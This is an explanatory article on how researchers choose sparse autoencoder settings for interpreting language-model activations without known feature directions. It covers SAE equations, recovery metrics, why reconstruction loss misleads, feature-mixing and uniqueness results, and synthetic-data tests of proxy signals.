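# Choosing sparse autoencoder hyperparameters without ground-truth feature directions

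## What a sparse autoencoder does and which settings must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large set, in the hope that each part has a meaning a person can recognise. Single neurons mostly lack such a meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained an SAE with 4,096 units on that model's 512 neurons. One of these units fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active.

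An SAE's hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training. The main ones are the number of units, the size of the step training takes at each update, and the number of units that may be active at once.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which mark a point in 512-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in this space. Such a direction is called a feature. If two features d₁ and d₂ are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂.

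A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two numbers. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

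A case with three features in a plane, from the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is small enough to do by hand. Put three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2. The activation is (2, 0). To read the features back, we take the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and replace negative numbers with zero. The result is 2, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first and second features are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The readout is then 1, 1, 0, which has the right features at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input. Superposition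 works as long as few features are active together, which is why sparsity matters.

Unlike in this example, the feature directions in a trained language model are unknown. An SAE has to learn both the directions and the inputs on which each one is active, using only a large number of activation vectors.

### The equations

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list f of mostly zero values, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

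f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the value of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. Each latent has its own row in the encoder matrix W_enc. The dot product of that row with the activation measures how strongly the two match. The encoder adds the bias b_enc and applies the activation function σ, which sets most results to zero. Each latent also has a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, then adds up the products and a fixed offset, b_dec. The hand calculation above is a small SAE with w₁, w₂ and w₃ as both encoder rows and decoder directions, no biases, and a σ that sets negative numbers to zero.

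In trained SAEs the encoder row and the decoder direction of a latent usually differ. Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents with similar decoder directions have encoder rows that tilt further apart, which helps to keep one from firing on the other's inputs. (They call the latents themselves "features", as many papers do. The two words are worth keeping apart, because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is the very thing in doubt.)

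Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss as small as possible. In general form the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f) + α·L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. Its average over many activations is the mean squared error, or MSE. In the second term, S(f) grows as more latents are active or as their values rise, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error.

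The third term deals with dead latents, which have stopped firing on any input. A latent that never fires doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no signal for changing it, and it tends to stay dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. To give dead latents a training signal, they use a group of them (typically the 512 closest to firing) to produce an approximation ê of the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct, e = x − x̂. The auxiliary loss L_aux is ‖e − ê‖², with a small weight α, typically 1/32. Together with a change to the starting weights, this left only 7% of latents dead in an SAE with 16 million of them. Bricken and colleagues had used a blunter method. At four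 points during training, they gave each dead latent a new direction copied from an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### What each setting controls

Width, also called dictionary size, is the number of latents. It limits how many separate directions the SAE can learn, and a wider SAE takes more compute to train. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. The activations don't show how many features the layer holds, so they can't be used to identify a correct width.

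The learning rate sets the size of the step that training takes at each update. It affects which solution training reaches and how many latents remain active, though it doesn't appear in the equations of the finished SAE. Bricken and colleagues list too high a learning rate among the causes of dead latents.

Sparsity has more methods for controlling it than any other setting. It is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Four common types of SAE differ mainly in how they reach a given L0.

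| Type | Latents that stay active | Penalty S(f) | What the trainer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | all with a positive value | sum of the values | coefficient λ |
| JumpReLU | those above a learned threshold, one per latent | number of active latents | coefficient λ |
| TopK | the k largest on each input | none | k |
| BatchTopK | the n × k largest in a batch of n inputs | none | k, as an average |

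The L1 type is the oldest of these, and its penalty is known to shrink every active latent. Suppose a feature is present with strength 2 and a latent points exactly along it. If the latent takes the value 2 − δ, the squared error is δ² and the penalty is λ(2 − δ). The sum is smallest at δ = λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent settles at 1.9 instead of the correct value of 2. Halving a latent's value while doubling the length of its decoder direction would also halve its penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1.

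*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which avoid the shrinkage by penalizing the number of active latents rather than their size. Because that number changes only in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the training code substitutes an artificial gradient in a narrow band around each threshold.

With both types, the trainer picks λ and finds out afterwards what L0 it produced. The λ needed for a given L0 varies between models. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs, aiming for about 16, 32 and 64 active latents. They used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on the language model GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the larger Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma coefficient is 5 times as large for 16 active latents but only 1.25 times as large for 64, so no fixed factor converts one set into the other. The λ needed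 also depends on how the code computes the loss. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty, so for a vector of 512 entries their λ would have to be 512 times as large in code that sums both. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead use a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

TopK SAEs need no such search. With k = 32, exactly 32 latents are active on every input, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. In a batch of 4,096 inputs with k = 32, it keeps the 131,072 largest values across the whole batch, and Bussmann and colleagues found inputs with a single active latent and others with more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the result for one input no longer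 depends on the other inputs.

Setting L0 directly is convenient, but it doesn't settle whether 32 is a better value than 16 or 64. Choosing well would require knowing the true L0, which is the average number of the network's own features active on one input. For a language model, both the true L0 and the features are unknown.

### What success would look like

If we had the ground truth, we would know the true feature directions and the inputs on which each one fires. A good SAE would have a decoder direction close to every true direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The latents come out of training in arbitrary order, so we would have to match them to features before computing any score.

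The alignment company Conjecture used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) for this in its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). For each true direction, find the most similar decoder direction, then average these best similarities. As *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the formula, for N true directions uᵢ and learned directions rⱼ:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

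Under this rule, one latent can be the best match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), as defined in *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), instead pairs latents and features one to one. It uses the pairing with the highest total similarity and averages the similarity over the pairs. The number of pairs equals the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller.

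This example uses two true directions in three-dimensional space, u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0), and three hypothetical SAEs.

| SAE | Decoder directions | MMCS | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | those of A, plus a second (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In SAE A, the best match for u₁ has similarity 1 and the best match for u₂ has similarity 0.8, so MMCS is 0.9. The best one-to-one pairing uses the same two matches, so MCC is also 0.9. SAE B has blended both features into one latent, and its other latent matches neither feature. MMCS counts the blended latent twice, with similarity 0.8 for u₁ and 0.6 for u₂, for an average of 0.7. MCC can use each latent only once, so it pairs the blended latent with u₁ for 0.8 and the other latent with u₂ for 0, for an average of 0.4.

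SAE C contains a duplicate latent. The duplicate doesn't affect MMCS, which averages over the true directions, because u₁ already has a perfect match. It doesn't affect MCC either, because there are two features and three latents, so the extra copy stays unpaired. Averaging over the latents instead would be worse, because the duplicate would raise the score from 0.90 to 0.93. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso detect duplicates with a separate metric, feature uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It is 2/3 for C and 1 for A.

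The two scores also treat sign differently. MCC uses the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent that points in the opposite direction from a feature counts as a perfect match. This is harmless when features can take negative values, as in the synthetic data of Song and colleagues. It is more questionable when the SAE's latents and the data's features can only be positive, because such a latent could never reconstruct the feature it supposedly matches.

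A latent can have a perfect decoder direction and still fire on the wrong inputs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Suppose a feature fires on 50 of 1,000 inputs, the latent fires on 40, and both fire on 30. Precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, is 30/40 = 0.75. Recall, the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects, is 30/50 = 0.6. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), which is about 0.67. Averaging F1 over all latents gives one score for the SAE. Raising the threshold at which a latent fires typically improves precision and lowers recall, but it need not change the latent's decoder direction, or therefore MMCS and MCC.

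All of these scores require the true feature directions, and F1 also requires the true firings. Researchers have both when they generate synthetic data from features they chose, but they have neither for a real language model, so they cannot compute any of the scores there. Conjecture's report raises this problem soon after introducing MMCS. Elhage and colleagues were not confident in any single definition of a feature, and Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are actually made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a metric that could serve the purpose that test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Reconstruction error is easy to compute on any model, but in the synthetic tests of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several types of SAE captured 67–73%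 of the variance in the activations while recovering almost none of the underlying features. Researchers choosing a width, learning rate and L0 for a language model must therefore use proxy measures, which need no ground truth but may or may not rise and fall with the scores above.

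## Why lower training loss does not mean better features

Engineers usually tune a machine-learning model by training it several times with different settings and keeping the version with the lowest loss on data held out from training. This works when the loss measures what the model is meant to do. A language model, for example, is meant to predict text, and its loss measures the error of its predictions.

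An SAE is meant to find the features of another network, but its loss measures only how accurately it reconstructs activations and how sparse its latents are. Training losses at different values of the sparsity coefficient λ are not even comparable, because changing λ changes the loss function.

### Comparing losses across sparsity settings

Take two hypothetical L1 SAEs, P and Q, where the loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latent values.

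| | Reconstruction error | Sum of latent values | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

P has the lower loss at λ = 0.1 and Q at λ = 0.3, though neither SAE has changed. To rank them, we would need to know the right λ, which the comparison was supposed to find.

Scoring each SAE with the λ used to train it doesn't help, because the smallest λ in the search always gives the lowest loss unless training goes wrong. The penalty is never negative, so reducing λ can only reduce the loss of a given SAE.

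Ranking SAEs by reconstruction error alone also fails to identify better features. For a layer of 512 neurons, an SAE with 1,024 latents can have one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. It reconstructs every activation exactly, with up to 512 latents active at once, but its latents are just the original neurons split by sign. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reconstruction is exact on new data too.

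Losses are comparable between SAEs with the same λ, or with the same L0 if they have no sparsity penalty. Even then, the SAE with the lower loss can have worse features.

### How the L1 penalty biases the answer

The simplest case is the shrinkage described earlier, which leaves a latent λ/2 below its correct value. With λ = 1 and a feature of strength 2, a latent with value x has the loss (2 − x)² + x. The loss is 2 at the correct value, x = 2, but falls to its minimum of 1.75 at x = 1.5. Weak features are affected most, and a latent for a feature of strength 0.5 or less never becomes active.

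Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage on a one-layer language model. The reconstructions of L1 SAEs were systematically too short, and the bias grew as λ rose. In their Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a latent fires and another sets its value, and the penalty applies only to the first part. This design removed the shrinkage, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

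A simpler fix would be to scale the values back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this doesn't fully repair an L1 SAE, because the penalty can also affect which directions it learns. For example, suppose two features at right angles often appear together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct them with values that sum to 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the pair equally well with a value of √2, about 1.41. The merged latent therefore has a lower penalty, and rescaling its value can't separate the two features.

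Gated SAEs improved reconstruction, but their latents weren't clearly easier to interpret. Raters judged whether they could interpret each latent, without knowing which SAE it came from, and scored it 0 for no, 1 for maybe or 2 for yes. Gated SAEs averaged 0.13 higher, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### The search for a better number

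Bricken and colleagues tried to replace the loss with a measure of total information, on the idea that the best decomposition would give the shortest combined description of the autoencoder and the data. But the measure didn't generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. A run with hundreds of active latents and a low reconstruction error could score better than a much sparser one.

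They relied instead on four signals: manual inspection of latents, the number of live latents and how often they fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features. Manual inspection was not always conclusive, since some latents that looked meaningless at first made sense after closer study.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied λ on small language models and plotted the unexplained variance against the number of active latents. The curves were smooth, with no bend or "knee" to indicate the right sparsity. If each activation were a sum of about 30 features, one might expect the error to fall steeply until about 30 latents were active and then level off. The researchers took the smooth curves as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, but added that confirming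 this would require many more experiments.

Another possible explanation is that SAEs with too few active latents learn the wrong directions, which lets them reconstruct better than they would with the correct ones.

### Two features and one active latent

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrates this with a case small enough to check by hand. Two features at right angles, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), always have strength 1 when present. The SAE has two latents, but only one may fire on each input. It has no biases, and its weights are tied, meaning that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. The reconstruction is then the point closest to the activation on the line spanned by the active latent's decoder direction.

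Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. The correct SAE has latents along u₁ and u₂. When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1), but only one latent can fire, so the reconstruction is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the squared error is 1.

If we replace the first latent with a mixture of 0.6 parts u₁ and 0.4 parts u₂, scaled to length 1, the new latent points along (0.83, 0.55). When feature 1 appears alone, the reconstruction is (0.69, 0.46) instead of (1, 0), for an error of 0.308. When both features appear, the reconstruction is (1.15, 0.77), for an error of 0.077.

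| Input | Probability | Error with separate latents | Error with the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed SAE has less than half the error of the correct SAE, but it scores lower on MMCS and MCC, which compare latents with the true directions. It scores about 0.92 on these metrics, while the correct SAE scores 1.

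In this example, feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so the latent along u₂ is not needed. Keeping the first latent at u₁ and pointing the second along (0.71, 0.71) would bring the error to zero. One could argue, then, that the data contain "feature 1" and "both", and that the SAE is right to learn those. But mixing can also give a lower error when each feature sometimes appears alone. Suppose feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together each have probability 0.3. The separate latents then have an average error of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. With the mixed latent, feature 2 alone still has its own latent and an error of 0, so the average error is 0.3 × 0.308 + 0.3 × 0.077, or about 0.115.

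### The general theorem

In this setup, mixing lowers the error if the features ever appear together. Suppose the first latent is tilted away from u₁ by a small angle θ, in radians. When feature 1 appears alone, the error rises from 0 to about θ². When both features appear, it falls from 1 to about 1 − 2θ. As θ shrinks, θ² shrinks faster than 2θ, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error. For example, if feature 1 appears alone on 90% of inputs and with feature 2 on only 1%, a tilt of 0.01 adds 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 to the average error and removes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

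The size of the tilt depends on how often the features occur together. If P₁ is the probability of feature 1 alone and P₁₂ the probability of both, the best angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁. This gives 32 degrees when the two cases are equally common, 6 degrees when both features occur together a tenth as often as feature 1 alone, and 0.6 degrees when P₁ is 90% and P₁₂ is 1%. The last tilt is too small to notice. But in a language model, each feature appears alongside many others, and many small tilts could add up.

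Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the result for any number of features under these assumptions:

- The features have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another.
- The SAE has one latent per feature, tied weights and no biases.
- It uses TopK, so at most k latents fire on each input.
- Some inputs have more than k active features.

On those inputs, some feature j is present but its latent is left out of the top k, while another latent i fires. Tilting latent i slightly towards feature j changes the average error at a rate of

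−2 × (probability of such an input) × (average product of the two features' strengths on such inputs)

This is always negative, so the correct SAE isn't a local minimum of the error. Training that starts from the correct SAE will move away from it.

One experiment used five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five. A second SAE started at the correct solution but was trained with L0 set to 1.8. When feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four features, the latents for those four tilted towards feature 0. They tilted away from it when the correlation was negative and didn't tilt when there was no correlation.

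The theorem predicts only the first of these results. In its formula, the tilt is always towards the missing feature because both strengths are positive. The difference probably comes from the biases, which ordinary SAEs have but the theorem leaves out. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. The latents then only have to correct for the feature appearing more or less often than average when they fire, which depends on the correlation. In practice, then, the danger is correlated features. Language has many of these, including negatively correlated ones. For example, text about French poetry rarely mentions Harry Potter, so a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

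The theorem also doesn't show that mixing stops when k reaches the true L0. The true L0 is an average, but mixing can lower a TopK SAE's loss if any input has more than k active features. If five features are each active 40% of the time, independently, the average is 2 but about 32% of inputs have three or more active features. Mixing could therefore still lower the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because it can assign more latents to inputs with more active features.

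That remaining pressure can be harmless. In one synthetic test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each of 3,200 features fired independently with the same probability, and an average of 20 fired per input. More than 40% of inputs must have had over 20 active features, yet a TopK SAE with k = 20 recovered 99.9% of the features. These features were uncorrelated, which fits the five-feature result.

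### Fifty features and the sparsity–reconstruction plot

The larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 features at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature fires on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. Correlations among the features are random, and the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

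At 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most common features were the most distorted. At 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

They then built an SAE by hand with the 50 true directions, allowed it 5 active latents, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73 and the hand-built SAE had an MSE of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would favor the trained SAE even though all its latents are wrong.

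This undermines the most common way of comparing types of SAE, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the type with the lower curve. On this data, a training method that always found the true features would have a higher curve than an ordinary SAE at every L0 below 11, so it would look worse.

A lower curve can have a good cause as well. Gated SAEs achieve theirs partly by removing shrinkage, which is a real error. The trouble is that better estimates of the latent values and more mixing both lower the curve. At the true L0 the conflict disappears in this toy model, because the correct dictionary can reconstruct almost everything. For a language model nobody knows where that point is, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from tests on language models that most published SAEs are below it. (They also propose a way of detecting the mixing from the overlap between decoder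 directions, c_dec, which bears on the choice of L0.)

Mixing could also hide the knee that Cunningham and colleagues looked for. Between L0 5 and L0 11, the correct dictionary's error falls from 4.88 to almost nothing. The trained SAE's error starts at 2.73, so it falls only a little over half as steeply. A correct L0 can exist without standing out in the curve, so the smooth curves from language models are weak evidence against a correct L0.

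### Many SAEs with the same error

When L0 is too high, the problem is different: the correct solution may have the lowest possible error, but so do many others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a proof for the extreme case in which all activations lie on one line. Suppose the only feature is v = (1, 0, 0) and it is present with strength 2. If one latent may fire, only a latent along v gives zero error. If two may fire, these directions also work:

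(0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0)

Suppose the true feature direction is v = (1, 0, 0), but an SAE learns the decoder directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0). With a latent value of 2 each, they add up to (2, 0, 0) because their second coordinates cancel, yet neither is close to v. Moving the 0.87 from the second coordinate to the third gives another SAE with zero error, and changing the angle gives infinitely many more. An L1 penalty would give these solutions a higher loss than one that uses v, since their latent values sum to 4 instead of 2. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so its reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

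Two SAEs with the same error and L0 can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with two inputs and two coordinates. In a simple version, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both use one latent per input and have a total squared error of 0.25, but they distort different coordinates. If the first coordinate encoded whether a statement is true and the second whether it is in French, the choice of SAE would matter a great deal.

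Larger tests show the same gap. In a second synthetic dataset from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, some features were far more common than others, as researchers expect in language models. Four types of SAE, all with the correct width and L0, explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error.

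The same paper tested how much reconstruction depends on learning decoder directions. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for normally trained SAEs. This constraint still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the constrained SAEs could learn a fair amount. But most of the explained variance evidently doesn't require finding directions far from random ones.

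Finally, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well and still have duplicated latents. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared TopK with a new type of sparse autoencoder designed to spread activity over more latents. TopK explained a larger fraction of the variance, for example 0.76 with about 32 active latents, but its most similar decoder directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. With about 128 active latents, a tenth of TopK's latents accounted for 86% of the total activity.

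### When a unique answer exists

If so many SAEs can fit the same data, the true features may not be recoverable even in principle. Long before SAEs, mathematicians studied a version of this question. They asked when an activation can be written as a sparse sum of directions from a given dictionary in only one way.

The best-known answer is the Donoho–Elad bound, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to features in language models. Let μ be the mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. If an activation is a sum of K directions, no other combination of K or fewer gives the same activation, provided that

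K < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

If two different combinations gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a set of directions whose weighted sum is zero. The other directions in that set must cancel the one with the largest coefficient, but each overlaps with it by at most μ, so there must be at least 1/μ of them. The whole set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ directions. Two combinations of K directions each contain at most 2K directions in total, so if 2K is smaller than 1 + 1/μ, they can't give the same activation.

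If the largest overlap is μ = 0.15, the bound is (1 + 6.67)/2 = 3.83, which guarantees uniqueness for at most 3 active features. SAEs for language models typically have dozens or hundreds of active latents. To guarantee uniqueness for 32 active features, the largest overlap would have to be below 0.016.

At realistic sizes, it may be impossible to keep an SAE's directions far enough apart to guarantee that a sparse code is unique. Among m directions in n dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), a limit known as the Welch bound. The Gemma SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so the limit is about 0.0205. Even at that minimum overlap, the Donoho–Elad bound could guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most 24 active latents, and the paper trained these SAEs with an L0 of 80 to 320.

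A decomposition can be unique even when it fails the bound, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example have μ = 0.5, so the bound guarantees uniqueness for only one active feature. But the bound ignores that SAE latents normally can't be negative. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions, and only that pair can produce it with positive strengths, so two active features are also recoverable. The simple readout in that example still returned them at half strength, so a one-step encoder can miss the answer even when it is unique.

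The bound is also pessimistic because it depends only on the worst pair. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a sharper criterion based on the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. A decomposition with fewer than half that many active directions is the unique sparsest one. For random directions in n dimensions, the spark is n + 1, so uniqueness holds for up to n/2 active features. The spark of a given dictionary is far harder to compute than the bound, because it requires searching through combinations of directions.

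In the synthetic tests above, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Decompositions with up to 50 active features were therefore unique, although the Donoho–Elad bound could have guaranteed this for no more than 5. The inputs had about 20 active features, so given the dictionary, practically every input had exactly one correct decomposition. Three of the four types of SAE still failed to find the dictionary.

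Both criteria assume the dictionary is known, but an SAE must learn it. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) proves that sparse data determine the dictionary in almost all cases, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if the data are sparse enough and contain enough different combinations of features. Small amounts of noise cause proportionally small errors. But for 50 features with exactly 11 active on each input, the paper's general guarantee requires about 19 trillion samples. The 50-feature SAE above succeeded with 15 million, so recovery is possible even when this condition, too, is not met.

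All these guarantees apply to decompositions that can use as many active directions as there are features present, and that reproduce the activation exactly or up to small noise. If L0 is too low, no such decomposition exists, and mixtures of features give a lower loss. SAEs trained on language models also have substantial reconstruction error. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a result that guarantees a TopK SAE's latents are unique, but only if its reconstruction error is zero.

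When reconstruction is imperfect, even fixing the dictionary may not determine which latents activate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The paper also shows that these differences cannot be large if the latents active on any two inputs are distinct enough that no combination of them nearly cancels. Unlike the classical conditions, this one applies only to combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can measure it on a trained SAE. However, meeting it does not show that the learned dictionary matches the true one.

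## Testing settings on synthetic data where the true features are known

No theorem guarantees that an SAE trained on a language model finds the right features, so researchers test settings by experiment. They choose feature directions, generate activations from them, and train many SAEs on those activations with different widths and sparsity settings. Since they know the true features, they can score each SAE with MMCS, MCC or F1 and see which settings recover the most features. Next, they look for a signal that they can measure without knowing the features and that peaks or changes abruptly at those same settings. Finally, they train SAEs on a real model's activations and pick the settings where the signal peaks or changes abruptly.

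The final step assumes that the signal behaves the same way on real and synthetic activations, but in the first thorough attempt it behaved differently.

### The 2022 study

In Conjecture's interim report, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space. According to a later walkthrough of the study, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), the dataset held about 15 million activations, each containing about five features on average. Some features were much more common than others, and some pairs tended to appear together.

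The researchers trained L1 SAEs on this data and were slightly surprised that it worked, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct the activations well and still miss the features. SAEs with 512 latents recovered almost all the features when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A coarse search is enough to find a range that wide, because trying 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 would hit it more than once. SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as there were features also recovered nearly everything, though recovery declined slowly towards the upper end.

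The code divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so wider SAEs seemed to need a larger coefficient, as if the two settings couldn't be tuned separately. If the latent values for some activation sum to 3, the penalty is the coefficient times 3/512 with 512 latents and 3/4,096 with 4,096 latents, so the same coefficient has an eighth of the effect. When the replication *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) removed the division, one coefficient worked across a broad range of widths. Sharkey later called the division a mistake, since the number of features in the data doesn't grow with the SAE.

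The division also makes the result on width harder to interpret. An SAE eight times too wide, trained with a coefficient of 0.3, was effectively trained with 0.3/8, or about 0.04, which is still just inside the good range. Some of the tolerance for extra width may therefore come from the tolerance for different penalties.

### Three signals that need no ground truth

Conjecture proposed three signals for finding good settings, hoping that if unusual data made one of them misleading, the others would still work.

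The simplest indicator of good settings is the onset of dead latents. In the synthetic data, latents almost never died while the SAE had no more latents than there were features, presumably because each latent had a feature to represent. They began to die when the SAE was too wide or the sparsity coefficient too high. The widest SAE with the highest coefficient and no dead latents was in the region where the true features were recovered best.

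The two parts of the loss give another signal. As the L1 coefficient rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat stretch, then dropped to zero because no latents fired any more. MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. This is plausibly because an SAE with one latent per feature has no sparser way to describe the data, so raising the coefficient changes little until latents start to stop firing. If the SAE is too narrow, there is no flat stretch, because any gain in sparsity makes the reconstruction less accurate.

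The most influential proposal was to compare SAEs with one another. Conjecture reasoned that an SAE could learn many sets of directions, only one of which is right. So it used a wider SAE in place of the ground truth and computed the MMCS between it and a smaller SAE, averaging over the smaller one's latents. If the smaller SAE is too narrow, it learns mixtures of features that the wider one doesn't share. If the smaller SAE is too wide, its surplus latents are dead or arbitrary and have no match. The score should therefore peak when the smaller SAE has the right width, and Conjecture reported that it did on the synthetic data.

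*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* disputes that reading of the plot, in which SAEs with half the correct number of latents seem to score highest. It suggests that a narrow SAE learns only the most common features, rather than mixtures of features. If a 256-latent SAE learned the 256 most common features perfectly, each of its latents would have an exact match in a good 512-latent SAE, for a score of 1. Its MMCS against all 512 true features would be only about 0.6, because half of them would have no match better than chance. Agreement between SAEs can therefore show that the latents they share are reliable without showing that the SAE is wide enough.

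### The same signals on a small transformer

Conjecture then trained SAEs on 256-dimensional activations from the second layer of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. None of the three signals was conclusive.

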